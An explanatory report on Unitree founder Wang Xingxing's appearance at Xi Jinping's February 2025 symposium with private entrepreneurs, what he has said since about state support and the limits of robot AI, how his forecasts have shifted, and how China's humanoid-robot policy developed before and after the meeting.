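# Wang Xingxing at Xi Jinping's February 2025 private enterprise symposium and China's robotics strategy

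## The meeting of 17 February 2025 and who was in the room

On the morning of 17 February 2025, Xi Jinping, China's president and Communist Party general secretary, held a symposium with leading private entrepreneurs in Beijing. At these formal meetings, China's leaders hear selected speakers and then give instructions. Six entrepreneurs spoke. Five came from large companies such as the telecoms group Huawei and the carmaker BYD. The sixth was Wang Xingxing, founder of Unitree, a Hangzhou robot maker with just under 500 employees. Liang Wenfeng, whose AI company DeepSeek had unsettled American stock markets the month before, attended but did not speak. Some observers took Wang's inclusion among the speakers as a sign that the Chinese state had made robots a priority. The strength of that interpretation depends first on what state media published about the meeting and what they left out.

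### Why the meeting drew attention

Relations between the party and private business had been poor for several years. In November 2020 Chinese officials stopped Ant Group, an affiliate of the e-commerce company Alibaba, from listing on the stock market, and Alibaba's founder Jack Ma largely withdrew from public view. The campaign that began that year brought strict rules for internet platforms and tutoring companies and tougher antitrust enforcement. RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, says the campaign made markets anxious and private firms less dynamic. The campaign had ended well before 2025 (Gordon, 2025, *Not just Alibaba's Jack Ma*), but analysts still treated the symposium as its symbolic close.

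Xi had last held a symposium for private companies on 1 November 2018, when more than 50 entrepreneurs attended and ten spoke. Some commentators in China were then arguing that the private sector had served its purpose and should make way for the state. Xi replied that private entrepreneurs were "our own people", a line cited in the newsletter Geopolitechs' account of the 2025 meeting, *China's President Xi Meets With Chinese Tech Business Leaders*. Geopolitechs also counts a July 2020 meeting in the series, but the seven speakers there included executives of state-owned companies and foreign investors. Caixin's *Xi Emphasizes Private Sector's Role in Rare Meeting with Business Titans* (2025) therefore accurately describes the 2025 symposium as the first of its kind since November 2018.

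By February 2025 the economy was weak, and US President Donald Trump had just put a 10 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. The good news was mostly about technology. DeepSeek had released AI models that matched American ones, reportedly after training them on a far smaller budget. Chinese shares listed in Hong Kong had been climbing since January in what China Policy's *Xi chairs symposium on private enterprise* calls a historic rally. Investors studied the guest list. Shares in the search company Baidu, whose chief executive was absent, fell 7 per cent, according to Caixin.

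### Wang Xingxing and Unitree

Wang was born in the eastern city of Ningbo in 1990. He was good at science, but his poor English marks kept him out of a top university. The South China Morning Post's *Meet Wang Xingxing, the young Chinese robotics star from Unitree* traces the company back to his student projects. As a first-year engineering student in Hangzhou, he built a small two-legged robot that could walk a few steps, on a budget of 200 yuan. In 2015, while studying for a master's degree at Shanghai University, he spent about 20,000 yuan on XDog, a four-legged prototype. XDog ran on electric motors, whereas the American company Boston Dynamics had favoured hydraulics. It won Wang 80,000 yuan in a local competition and a good deal of press coverage. After a short spell at the drone maker DJI, he founded Unitree in August 2016 with 2 million yuan from a private investor. The young company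 struggled for a long time to find funding for its robot dogs, according to a commentary on the Zhengzhou government's website.

Unitree sells four-legged robots and humanoid robots, which are roughly human in shape and usually have two legs and two arms. Chinese policy debates use two labels for this kind of business, embodied AI and hard tech. Embodied AI, which Chinese documents also call "embodied intelligence", is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot. Hard tech is technology built on engineering and manufacturing, such as chips, batteries and robots, as opposed to internet services.

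Unitree became famous in late January 2025, when its humanoids performed a folk dance on the Spring Festival Gala, the variety show that the state broadcaster CCTV airs nationwide every Lunar New Year. The company's robots had appeared on the programme once before. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, reports that each movement had to be timed to the millisecond and that every robot went through 10,000 simulated runs before the show. Wang attended the symposium about three weeks after the broadcast.

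Unitree was still privately owned at the time of the meeting. It has since listed on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies. Its second day of trading was 20 August 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *宇樹科技の王興興会長「フィジカルAIロボットの自己進化を推進中」* (2026). Before the listing, Yin (2026) described the company as set to become China's first listed maker of humanoid robots in *Unitree’s Wang Xingxing says robot firm will explore broader range*.

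### The six speakers

The main record of the meeting is the official summary, or readout, issued by the state news agency and published in full in English as Xinhua's *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025). It confirms that the meeting took place on 17 February, not in January, as Wikipedia has stated. Four of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body, attended: Xi, Premier Li Qiang, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang and Wang Huning, who heads the party's main advisory body and presided over the meeting. Five other senior officials also attended, along with the heads of government departments and of the official federation of private business.

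The entrepreneurs spoke first. Xinhua listed all six by name and title but summarized their remarks in one sentence, saying they had shared "insights and suggestions" on developing the private sector under new circumstances. Nothing more came out for four days. Goh, reporting for Reuters, described public discussion of the meeting as "highly controlled" and noted that state media had at first released only Xi's side of it.

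On 21 February the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, published a summary of the entrepreneurs' remarks. Two English-language reports relay parts of it, Goh's and a fuller one by Diep Anh (2025), in *What did China’s leading tech executives discuss in meeting with President Xi*. Put together, they give this much of the six speeches:

| Speaker | Company | Remark relayed from the *People's Daily* |
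|---|---|---|
| Ren Zhengfei | Huawei (telecoms equipment, chips) | Worries that China lacks its own chips and operating systems have eased |
| Wang Chuanfu | BYD (electric cars) | China's electric car industry began from nothing and has achieved remarkable results |
| Liu Yonghao | New Hope (animal feed) | None in either report |
| Yu Renrong | Will Semiconductor (chips) | More and more of the supply chain is Chinese |
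| Wang Xingxing | Unitree (robots) | "Both our company and I were born and raised in China" |
| Lei Jun | Xiaomi (phones, cars) | "There is nothing that cannot be overcome" |

These reports preserve only one sentence of Wang's speech, about where he and his company come from. By Diep Anh's account, Xi responded by praising Wang and remarking that the country's drive for innovation needs contributions from younger generations. Such personal acknowledgement from Xi is rare in the published record of the morning, but its subject was Wang's youth. These fragments don't show whether Wang asked for funding or orders, or talked about robots at all. The selected remarks are also plainly cheerful. Xinhua credited the six with "suggestions", and people who make suggestions to a government usually want something changed, yet the relayed remarks contain no request or complaint. The newspaper's editors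 probably left those out.

### Xi's speech

Xi's own remarks are much better documented. Besides the readout, the party journal *Qiushi* printed a longer text in August 2025, and Pekingnology's *Xi's speech to private entrepreneurs in Feb 2025 now available* (2025) translates it in full.

Xi spent most of the speech reassuring the entrepreneurs. He told them that the party's basic policies towards private business "cannot and will not be changed", much as he had told their predecessors in 2018. He reminded them that private firms made up over 92 per cent of all enterprises and provided more than half of tax revenue and over 80 per cent of urban jobs. He conceded that new technology was hitting some traditional firms hard, that exporters were under pressure, and that some local governments were not carrying out the policies meant to help. But he called these difficulties local and temporary,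 and said that they could be solved.

He then went through the complaints that private companies raise most often. On market access, he wanted a new "negative list", under which firms may enter any business that the list does not forbid. On finance, he promised continued work on loans that are hard to get and expensive, a problem he called long-standing. He was more specific about unpaid bills. Government bodies and state-owned companies, above all those that the central government owns, had to take the lead in paying what they owed to private suppliers. They could draw on special local-government bonds to do so, and they were not to clear one batch of debts while running up another. Xi also demanded an end to arbitrary fees, fines, inspections and seizures, and to the practice of officials enforcing the law outside their own area or for profit. (China's legislature already had a draft law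 on the private economy before it.)

Xi attached conditions to the reassurance. He said the state would protect only lawful interests and would investigate illegal conduct by companies of any ownership. He also said entrepreneurs should love their country, stick to their core business, treat workers properly and use their wealth to promote "common prosperity". They should innovate and contribute to "new quality productive forces", the leadership's phrase for growth driven by advanced technology.

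Neither version of the speech mentions robots or artificial intelligence. The passage closest to Unitree's concerns is in the *Qiushi* text, where Xi said he wanted capable private firms to lead national research projects and to have more access to the state's major research facilities. This applies to battery and chip companies as much as to robot makers. The readout omits the passage, so the public did not learn of it until August.

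Robots may have come up that morning even though neither official version of the speech mentions them. *Qiushi* presented its text as the "main part" of the speech, and Xi certainly said more than it contains. Both versions omit his reply to Wang, as well as a passage, released separately, in which he praised clothing and shoe companies in Fujian and Zhejiang for sticking to one trade for decades and becoming world-famous brands. The omission of robotics shows only that Party editors chose not to include it in the official account, either at first or when they published the second version six months later.

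### The other guests

Xinhua's readout named no entrepreneurs other than the six speakers, referring only to "representatives of private enterprise executives". The evidence that Liang Wenfeng and Jack Ma attended comes from other state media. Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with CCTV, listed both men among the participants (Global Times, *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector*, 2025). *Who are the tech giants attending symposium with President Xi?* (Guo, 2025), an article for the state broadcaster's international channel, identified both from official video. Liang's presence is therefore about as certain as Wang's, although Wang, unlike Liang, spoke at the meeting and was named in the readout. A few guests confirmed their own attendance, including Xu Ming, head of the satellite company Galaxy Space, who spoke to Global Times the same day.

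Accounts disagree on how many entrepreneurs attended. Guo wrote of "dozens", and figures of "two dozen" and "more than a dozen" also circulated. RIETI's figure of 31 is the best because it comes with a breakdown by company, region and age. The lower figures may count only the guests reporters could identify. Of the 31, six ran companies headquartered in Zhejiang province, five of them in Hangzhou, where Unitree, DeepSeek and Alibaba are based. The guests also included the heads of dairy and pig-farming companies and a cybersecurity firm, but no property developer. Five guests were born after 1980, and Wang was the only one born in the 1990s. Reports give his age as 34 or 35. He turned 35 in 2025, so he was 34 at the meeting unless his birthday falls on or before 17 February.

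Gordon reports that Chinese commentators studied the pictures and drew up seating charts to work out which companies stood highest in favour. Xinhua's readout did not explain the seating. Wang sat in the front row, a detail the South China Morning Post used to open its profile. From the footage, Geopolitechs identifies at least seven people in that row who did not speak, including Jack Ma, Liang Wenfeng, Pony Ma of the internet company Tencent, Zeng Yuqun of the battery maker CATL and the chairman of a baby-formula company. If all six speakers also sat there, the row held at least 13 of the 31 guests. Wang shared this prominent position with Liang and Jack Ma but, unlike them, was invited to speak.

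It is unclear whether Xi shook hands with Wang. Xi did shake hands with entrepreneurs at the symposium, and a photograph in the *China Daily* article *Xi stresses support for private sector* (Mo, 2025) shows him greeting Ren Zhengfei, the 80-year-old founder of Huawei. Neither Xinhua's readout nor the reports by Goh and Diep Anh mention a handshake with Wang. Even if there was one, it would be weak evidence of a particular interest in robots, since Xi also greeted Ren.

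## What Wang Xingxing has said about state support for robots

Only one sentence of Wang's speech at the symposium became public, but he spoke to state television afterwards and has given many interviews and speeches since. He often thanks the state in general terms, but he doesn't say which grant, fund or government order helped Unitree, and he hardly ever asks for such support. He is much more specific about what robots still cannot do.

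### The interview after the symposium

After the meeting, Wang gave an interview to China Media Group, the state body that runs CCTV. CGTN's short English summary, *Unitree Robotics CEO on AI-driven humanoid robot evolution*, reported that he discussed "the government's strong support for private businesses". The wording is CGTN's, and the summary does not quote Wang on the subject. The phrase refers to support for private business in general, the theme of Xi's speech that day, not for robots in particular.

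Wang expected humanoid robots to make a significant leap by the end of 2025. He expected their use in services and industry to grow over the coming years, but thought homes would take longer because robots there have to be safer. He told CCTV that AI-driven robots were improving faster than he had expected and would reach "a whole new level" by the end of the year, the South China Morning Post reported. Wang declined the newspaper's request for an interview.

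On 29 January, just after the Spring Festival Gala and before the symposium, CGTN's *Robotics entrepreneur* (2025) reported Wang's hope that all of society would work together on AI robots. He has since regularly made similar appeals to the public, other companies and foreign countries, but seldom to the government.

### Thanks to the state, and few requests

On 15 July 2025 the State Council Information Office, the Chinese government's press office, presented Wang and four other entrepreneurs to Chinese and foreign reporters. The official theme was entrepreneurs as "outstanding builders" of Chinese socialism, and the host began by recalling Xi's speech at the February symposium. A CCTV reporter quoted Xi's line that the time was right for private entrepreneurs and asked the guests when they had felt this most strongly. Wang talked about sales of the G1, a small humanoid that Unitree had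 released the year before, then credited "good policies and good soil" with giving companies the confidence to invest in research and production. Zhitongcaijing's *A number of private entrepreneurs including Yushu Wang Xingxing* (2025) contains a transcript of the event.

The question left Wang little room to answer differently, but another guest went further than he did. Liu Baiqi, who runs a private rocket company, welcomed a specific measure, an 18 June rule change that opened a route to the STAR Market for commercial space companies. Liu also said he hoped to take part in national projects such as deep-space exploration, the kind of polite request that Wang could have made but didn't.

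Wang also said little about policy to foreign and Hong Kong reporters. When the South China Morning Post asked how China and the United States differed, he said that China was strong in manufacturing and hardware and America in AI software, and called for open cooperation. Japan's Asahi newspaper asked how tariffs and the decoupling of supply chains would affect Unitree. Wang replied, without mentioning tariffs, that the industry was young, that people could be patient and that progress needed a global effort.

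Wang gave his most direct answer about state support the following month, when Dou asked him in *Unitree founder Wang Xingxing to People's Daily* what support the robot industry needed. "The government already provides us with strong support," he said. He then asked the public to keep an open mind about new technology and to stay confident through the industry's ups and downs, which he called "the biggest support". Earlier in the interview he had described two shortages that a government might help with, but he did not request help with either. Robots need large clusters of computers, because a humanoid's battery cannot power much computing on board, and the industry lacks people, especially AI specialists. He suggested that factories could have their own computing centres and said that Unitree worked closely with universities.

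In June, at the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in Tianjin (Summer Davos), Wang was asked what explained Unitree's growth. He put demand for robots first, then added the business-friendly policies and deep pool of talent in Zhejiang, his home province, according to Geopolitechs' *Unitree CEO Wang Xingxing on Robotics, Industrial Challenges, and Growth* (2025). In November, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, he said he was "deeply grateful for China's supportive ecosystem for startups", according to Deep News' *Unitree Robotics Wang Xingxing* (2025).

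In February 2026 Wang came closest to naming a gap the state could fill, when he listed a lack of standardized application scenarios among the industry's bottlenecks, according to TechNode (2026). Governments can help write standards and provide places to test robots, and Wang had become a vice-chairman of China's standards committee for humanoid robots three months earlier. But TechNode does not report that he asked the government to act. After Unitree's listing in August he called for collective effort and sustained investment "from the entire sector", in the words of Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). In September he addressed a conference on the private economy in Wenzhou, an obvious place to raise policy, but the accounts in China Youth Daily (2026) and from the Hong Kong China News Agency (2026) cover only what he said about technology.

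His praise is weak evidence that policy has served robot makers well. An executive has little to gain from criticizing the government in the party's newspaper or at a government press conference, and editors can remove any criticism he makes. Unitree also spent much of this period preparing to list on a Chinese stock exchange, which was a bad time to quarrel with officials. His silence about subsidies is just as hard to interpret, because a company that sells abroad has good reason not to advertise help from Beijing. In June 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, accused Unitree of benefiting from "generous state subsidies" (Campbell, 2026, *The Robots Cometh*, Time magazine).

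Wang's remarks about technology deserve more trust because they are often unflattering to his own industry. He told the *People's Daily* that China had fewer AI specialists and that mass adoption in homes or factories was not yet feasible. State media evidently let him be frank about robots, so his lack of similar frankness about policy looks more like caution than contentment, though he may simply have had few complaints.

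### Older remarks that resurfaced in 2025

The day after the symposium, the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost published an English-language "exclusive" with Wang. *General-Purpose Large Models for Robots Will be Achieved by Yearend* (Sun, 2025) opens with the symposium but later says the interview took place in April 2024. ChinaTalk's annotated translation, *Unitree CEO on China's Robot Revolution*, gives the same date, so nothing Wang said in the interview can be a response to the meeting with Xi. Wang's comment that resources "tilt" towards work that fits the times also predates the symposium. It comes from a 2024 interview with the Chinese business outlet LatePost.

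Wang was blunter in the TMTPost interview, which he gave before he became famous. He predicted that at least one company in the world would have a fairly general AI model for robots by the end of 2025. He hoped it would be Unitree but thought an American company was more likely. He also said it might take three to five years or more, because breakthroughs depend partly on luck.

Wang said the rush of humanoid start-ups in 2023 began because Tesla had started making humanoids. Governments and other organizations then wanted to start early, he said, rather than wait for Elon Musk to succeed and have to catch up. An anonymous robotics specialist who comments on the translation for ChinaTalk considers this explanation too simple. The specialist thinks years of slow progress in batteries and electric motors had made practical humanoids possible by about 2020 or 2021, and that Tesla only triggered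 the rush. In both accounts, governments became interested after the technology had begun to look promising.

Wang also told TMTPost that there was "certainly no shortage of funds" in the industry and that some companies were worth a billion yuan after a single year. He said too much money was pointless before the industry took off, because nobody had yet proved the technology or the business model and companies would waste it. In bike-sharing, by contrast, the business model worked and companies needed money only to expand. This view may explain why he asks for so little money. If he still held it in 2025, larger subsidies would not have been a priority for him.

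### Why he calls AI the bottleneck

Wang's reasoning about money rests on his view, held since at least 2024, that software limits robots more than hardware does. Without the right software, he told TMTPost, even the best hardware is "just an expensive pile of metal". He thought a company with enough cash could set up mass production within a few months to a year. At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2025, he again said that hardware was good enough but embodied AI was not, according to Geopolitechs' *Current Robot‘s Embodied AI Remain Inadequate* (2025).

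The weakness he has in mind is that robots generalise poorly, meaning they struggle with tasks or places for which they were not specifically trained. At the same conference a year later, he said that with enough data and dedicated training, many AI models succeed almost 100 per cent of the time in a fixed setting (China Electronics News, 2026). He said the success rate drops sharply if the object or the room changes.

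Wang argued that chatbots avoid this problem because their input and output are both digital text, which leaves little room for physical error. A robot's sensors measure the world imperfectly and its limbs do not follow commands exactly, so its hand ends up a few millimetres or centimetres from where it should be. Wang calls this poor "alignment" between model and robot, meaning physical accuracy rather than the alignment of AI with human values. Qianlong (2026) reported that by October 2026 he considered planning and navigation largely solved, while robots still handled objects too unreliably and imprecisely.

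He has also argued with colleagues about which kind of AI will close the gap. Many robot companies rely on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. In August 2025 Wang said that companies could not collect enough good data for these models to deal with the real world. He preferred world models, which learn to predict how a scene will change. He said people scolded him for this view. Unitree now works on both kinds of model.

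AI and hardware problems are harder to separate than Wang suggests. Sensors and motors cause part of the alignment error, and in February 2026 he listed the low production yield of core components among the bottlenecks. He also has a commercial interest in calling hardware good enough, since Unitree's strength is making robot bodies. But his diagnosis also points to a weakness at Unitree. JPMorgan analysts quoted by Qianlong argue that value is moving from the robot's body to its brain and that Unitree has yet to prove itself there.

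As a remedy, Wang proposes letting AI do more of the engineering. Leading AI models would search the research literature, write control programs and train them in simulation. The AI would then test the programs on many real robots, score the results and keep the best versions for the next round. In September 2026 he hoped this cycle would truly get going within one or two years. After that, he said, computing power and electricity, rather than "a few programmers", would speed up progress.

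### The 80 per cent test

In August 2025 Wang began to call the breakthrough he was waiting for the industry's "ChatGPT moment", when robots would become generally useful as suddenly as chatbots had. According to Liu and Qiao (2025), in *Robotics Industry's 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in One to Five Years*, his first test was whether a robot in a place it had never seen could hand a bottle of water to one person in a large group when its owner told it to. By November he had put a number on it, as the title of Deep News' *Wang Xingxing on Embodied AI's "ChatGPT Moment"* (2025) indicates.

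In his Beijing speech, Wang said that to pass, a robot had to manage about 80 per cent of everyday tasks in any unfamiliar place or home. In Wenzhou three weeks later, he said it had to complete about 80 per cent of tasks in about 80 per cent of unfamiliar settings, with only spoken instructions. The Wenzhou test is easier, because a robot could just meet it, fail completely in the remaining settings, and so complete only 64 per cent of tasks overall (0.8 × 0.8). Wang's example was a robot that enters a strange house, hears "tidy up the room" and does so without prior training.

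Others in the industry have set similar thresholds. Wang He, founder of the Chinese robot company Galbot, told the same Beijing conference that robots should succeed 70 to 80 per cent of the time, untrained, at tasks that people need no special training for, and that he expected this in 2028. Neither man's threshold covers speed, and Wang Xingxing has admitted that Unitree's robots are less efficient than human workers. The 80 per cent test also ignores the consequences of failure. Failing one time in five may be tolerable for picking up socks but not for carrying a hot pan past a child.

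### How his forecasts have moved

Some of Wang's forecasts are about a technical breakthrough and others are about large-scale use, which would come later, so they are easy to misread.

| Date | Audience | What he expected | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | TMTPost | A fairly general AI model for robots, from any company | By end of 2025, possibly 3–5 years or more |
| February 2025 | State television | Humanoids at "a whole new level" | By end of 2025 |
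| June 2025 | Summer Davos | Robots that tidy rooms and deliver items | 1–2 years |
| July 2025 | State Council press conference | Faster and faster adoption | Over the next 3–5 years |
| August 2025 | Reporters | "ChatGPT moment" | 1–5 years |
| August 2025 | *People's Daily* | Notable progress towards mass adoption | 3–5 years, homes later |
| February 2026 | Reported by TechNode | Large-scale commercial use | 3–5 years, 10 at most |
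| July 2026 | Time | "ChatGPT moment" | 2–10 years |
| August 2026 | World Robot Conference | "ChatGPT moment" | 2–3 years at best, 5–10 at worst |
| October 2026 | Shanghai industry fair | Turning point for embodied AI | 1–2 years |

The February 2025 forecast is too vague to be proved clearly wrong. It held up well for movement. Wang told the *People's Daily* that August that half a year earlier he would not have believed his robots could compete in martial arts so soon, because he had expected it to take at least one or two years. But the leap he promised in useful work did not come. In November 2025 he still described stable, efficient AI models for factory robots as a major challenge worldwide, and in August 2026 he said that robots needed retraining for every new task (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from*). By that account,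 the general robot model he had predicted in 2024 did not arrive by the end of 2025, although his longer estimate could still prove right.

Wang was most optimistic in June 2025. In Xinhua's *Unitree Robotics shares vision for China's robot revolution* (2025), he said robots would gain general abilities for shops and homes "within the next year or two". At Summer Davos he added that they would work in factories by 2026 and might even enter homes on a large scale. In October 2026 Unitree and other companies were running pilot programmes in factories, so his factory prediction was partly right. But he still described a robot that could tidy an unfamiliar home as a future breakthrough.

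His predicted date for the "ChatGPT moment" became later, then earlier. In August 2025 he said it would come by 2030 at the latest. He later told Time that it could come as late as 2036, and he repeated the longer range in Beijing the day after Unitree's shares began trading, when investors would have welcomed an earlier date. Two months later he cut the wait to a year or two. China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026) reports that he did so because of OpenAI's GPT-6, which Unitree was testing on its robots with results he called very good. He thought that GPT-7, due in 2027, might remove the remaining bottlenecks, and said his biggest mistake had been "not believing in AI enough". Later that month, at a conference for Unitree's business partners, he said the wait could also be two to three years.

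Wang's estimate is a poor guide to the date because its upper limit fell from ten years to two or three within about two months, though a new AI model is a reasonable ground for changing a forecast. Since August 2025, he has put the lower limit one or two years away each time he has given it.

### Safety and the limits of control

Wang has consistently put homes last for safety reasons, and at Summer Davos he gave an example. A customer had used a robot built on Unitree's platform at a public event, and it stepped on a little girl's shoe. It missed her foot and did not fall on her, but Wang called the incident "a major red flag". He said safety might matter even more than technical problems for machines that work close to people. He also said the industry needed to think ahead about the ethics of living with robots and retraining workers.

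He sounded more relaxed with Time a year later. He told Campbell that adoption would go step by step, and that companies could move robots to another sector if they did badly in one or people disliked them there. He said everything therefore stayed "well within controllable boundaries". This fairly describes how a firm might withdraw a product that customers reject, but it does not address the dangers Campbell raises, such as criminals hacking a robot inside a home, or mass unemployment where robots work well and employers like them. Wang's answer also fits badly with his expectation of explosive growth once robots pass the 80 per cent test.

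In the 2024 interview, he imagined a less manageable future in which robots build ever smaller robots until some are the size of cells. He said governments would then need regulations to stop them from multiplying and using up resources, which is the clearest task he has given the state in any of these remarks.

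## China's robotics policy before and after the meeting

Wang seldom says what help Unitree has received from the state. Policy documents and the company's stock listing filings are more informative, and their dates show which measures the symposium could have influenced.

Chinese industrial policy usually starts with a document that names an industry and sets goals for it. The document seldom comes with a budget. Local governments, state funds, regulators and state-owned companies learn from it what the leadership wants, then provide money, place orders or write rules. Being named also raises an industry's status, which attracts private investors.

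| Date | Measure | What it provides | Timing relative to the symposium |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Beijing city's robot plan | Status, support for an innovation centre | 20 months before |
| November 2023 | National guidance on humanoid robots | Goals, promises of funds, standards and help with listing | 15 months before |
| January 2024 | Seven ministries' opinions on future industries | Status | 13 months before |
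| August 2024 | Beijing robot fund invests in Unitree | 150 million yuan | Almost 6 months before |
| December 2024 | Private economy bill reaches the legislature | Rules | 2 months before |
| 5 March 2025 | Government Work Report | Status, a promise of more funding | 16 days after |
| 6 March 2025 | Shanghai exchange's humanoid robot meeting | Contact with the stock market | 17 days after |
| November 2025 | Seats on the national standards committee | Status, a say in the rules | 9 months after |
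| 2026 | Five-year plan for 2026–2030 | Status, a promise of funding and shared risk | About a year after |
| August 2026 | Unitree's listing | 6.1 billion yuan, mostly from investors other than the state | 18 months after |

### The 2023 guidance

The main national policy on humanoid robots is the industry ministry's *Guiding Opinions on the Innovative Development of Humanoid Robots*, which China Daily reported on 2 November 2023. The ministry predicted that humanoids would transform how people live and work, as computers, smartphones and new-energy vehicles had.

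The ministry set goals for 2025 and 2027. By 2025, China was to make breakthroughs in robots' "brain" (the AI that perceives and decides), "cerebellum" (the software that controls movement) and limbs. Chinese companies were to mass-produce humanoids of an advanced international standard and try them out in factories, services and dangerous work. The ministry also wanted two or three companies with global influence and two or three industrial clusters. By 2027, it wanted a secure supply chain, large-scale production and for the industry to become an important new source of growth.

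The guidance sets no budget, but it lists most of the measures that officials later used. It calls for national standards, testing centres, shared training data and pilot projects in which companies compete to solve set tasks. It encourages local governments to write their own policies and calls for using an existing state fund for manufacturing upgrades to attract private capital. It also commits to helping leading companies raise money on the stock market. Unitree's 2026 listing therefore followed a policy the ministry had announced 15 months before Xi met Wang.

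Unitree's record suggests that China only partly met the 2025 goals. The company shipped more than 5,500 humanoids that year, enough to count as mass production. But Unitree said in the May 2026 version of its prospectus that it had not yet put its own general AI models into its robots on a large scale, because such models were still being tested worldwide. Imported materials also made up about 20 per cent of its purchases, so it still depended partly on foreign suppliers.

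In January 2024 the industry ministry and six other bodies issued a broader document on future industries, *Implementation Opinions of Seven Ministries* (2024). It put humanoid robots first among ten signature products, according to *SSE Hosts Humanoid Robot Industry Symposium to Actively Embrace Future-oriented Industries* (Zhang Shuxian, 2025). Humanoids had a prominent place in national policy a year before Unitree's robots danced at the Spring Festival Gala.

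### Local plans

Some cities acted before the ministry. Beijing announced a robot plan for 2023–2025 on 28 June 2023, four months before the national guidance. The plan covered humanoids, key component development and support for an innovation centre, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Reveals Plan to Boost Local Robot Industry* (2023). By early November, several companies had registered the centre as a business in the city's main development zone. They planned to build hardware and software that the whole industry could use, as Xinhua's *Beijing Establishes Humanoid Robot Innovation Center* (2023) reports.

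Five Shanghai departments, including the finance bureau, signed the city's plan for intelligent robots (2023) on 19 October. Chongqing's plan for AI and service robots (2023) followed on 15 December and runs to 2027. Two days after the symposium, Zhan (2025) wrote in *民营企业座谈会上,90后的他为何“出圈”?* that Shenzhen, Shandong and Anhui already had such policies too. Zhan also counted 451,700 companies in China's "intelligent robot industry" at the end of 2024. That figure must include many firms with only a loose connection to robots, but it suggests how attractive the label had become.

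Local governments kept publishing plans after the symposium. Dongguan's plan (2025), dated 10 April, aims for more than 1,000 companies in the city's robot cluster by 2027, with combined revenue above 100 billion yuan. Dongguan's officials based the plan on Guangdong province's industrial programme for 2025 and the city's own measures on AI in manufacturing, though the symposium may have encouraged them. The plan also resembles those other cities had been writing since 2023.

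### The work report and the Shanghai exchange

On 5 March 2025, Premier Li Qiang delivered the Government Work Report, his annual policy statement to the legislature. It named embodied AI for the first time, listing it with biomanufacturing, quantum technology and 6G as industries of the future to foster. It also promised a mechanism to increase funding for such industries, according to gov.cn, the central government's website. A separate passage listed "intelligent robots" with connected cars and AI phones as products to develop.

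The leadership probably chose both the two-word phrase in the report and the symposium's guest list because it was already interested in the technology. The phrase's timing makes it the most suggestive evidence that the symposium changed policy, but officials draft the report over several months, and Li was already collecting comments on a draft in January. Someone could still have added the phrase after the symposium on 17 February, though the earlier documents make that explanation unnecessary.

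The report gave the industry status and a promise of money, but no specific amount for robots. The consultancy Trivium China (2025) expected large amounts of state funding for research combining AI and robotics. In the same month, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, announced a state venture capital fund for young companies in frontier technology. Such a fund suits start-ups better than Unitree, which made a profit in 2024.

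On 6 March, the day after Li's speech, the Shanghai Stock Exchange brought together more than 20 robot companies and professional institutions. Some of the companies asked for more money and data for their industry. The exchange promised to make the STAR Market's rules more accommodating and to improve its existing measures on listings and mergers. It did not announce a new fund or a special route for robot makers.

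Zhang's account of the exchange's meeting opens with the achievements of DeepSeek and Unitree, then cites the work report and the documents of 2023 and 2024, but not Xi's symposium. Zhang also writes that the work report gave humanoids "unprecedented strategic significance". This overstates the report, since the relevant passages name embodied AI and intelligent robots each as one item in a list.

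### The private economy law

The Private Economy Promotion Law deals with many of the complaints Xi discussed at the symposium. At a State Council Information Office press conference on 8 May 2025, Vice-Minister of Justice Wang Zhenjiang said the drafters had studied Xi's speech of 17 February. Zheng Bei, a deputy head of the planning agency, called the law a major step in carrying out the speech.

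According to the same press conference, seventeen central bodies had already drafted the bill, published it for comment and sent it to the legislature in December 2024. Legislators considered it that month and again in February and April 2025. They passed it on 30 April, and it took effect on 20 May. The process began before Xi's speech, though the speech may have affected the later revisions or added urgency.

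Like Xi's speech, the law covers two issues that matter for Unitree, private firms' role in national research projects and their access to state research facilities. Wang Zhenjiang said that the drafters had added these provisions after a July 2024 meeting of the party's Central Committee. Xi was therefore restating research policy that was already in the bill.

The law has 78 articles and applies to all private companies. It requires equal treatment in access to markets, finance and land, and forbids officials from enforcing rules outside their jurisdiction without authority. It may help robot makers in their dealings with local officials, but it provides no grants or purchase orders for robots.

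### Standards and the five-year plan

In April 2025 the authorities approved work on China's first national standards for humanoids, which the 2023 guidance had called for. The standards cover perception, planning, movement and the performance of tasks. Standards define what a product must do and how to test it, so buyers can compare robots and component makers can design parts that fit more than one model. The Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development* (2025) gives companies in the city's development zone much of the credit for the approval.

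In November 2025 the industry ministry appointed Wang to its standards committee for humanoid robots, along with Peng Zhihui, co-founder of the Shanghai robot maker AgiBot. Committee members can argue for tests that suit their own machines and learn early what regulators want. The symposium may have helped Wang get the seat, since it had raised his standing with officials nine months earlier. But he was an obvious candidate anyway, because Unitree sold more humanoids than any other company that year. Peng's appointment also suggests that the ministry wanted leading manufacturers in general on the committee.

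China's five-year plan for 2026–2030 keeps embodied AI among the industries of the future and calls for mechanisms to increase funding and share risk, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026). Sharing risk matters because most early products in the field lose money. The plan's main effect is to make the policy last. It gives ministries and provinces a reason to keep budgeting for embodied AI, whereas a phrase in one work report can disappear the next year.

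### Too many robot makers

This way of supporting an industry tends to produce too many companies. When Beijing makes a sector a priority, dozens of city governments want their own cluster, and each has a reason to keep its local firms in business. In November 2025, China's planning agency warned that too many companies were making near-identical humanoids, which could flood the market and crowd out research.

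Xinhua's figures show why officials might worry. China has more than 140 humanoid makers, which together ship 14,400 robots a year. Unitree ships 5,500 of those, more than a third. If the counts are comparable, the other makers average about 65 robots a year each, too few for most to cover the cost of developing a robot. Demand is growing quickly, though. Global shipments reached about 19,100 in the first half of 2026 alone, and over 97 per cent came from China.

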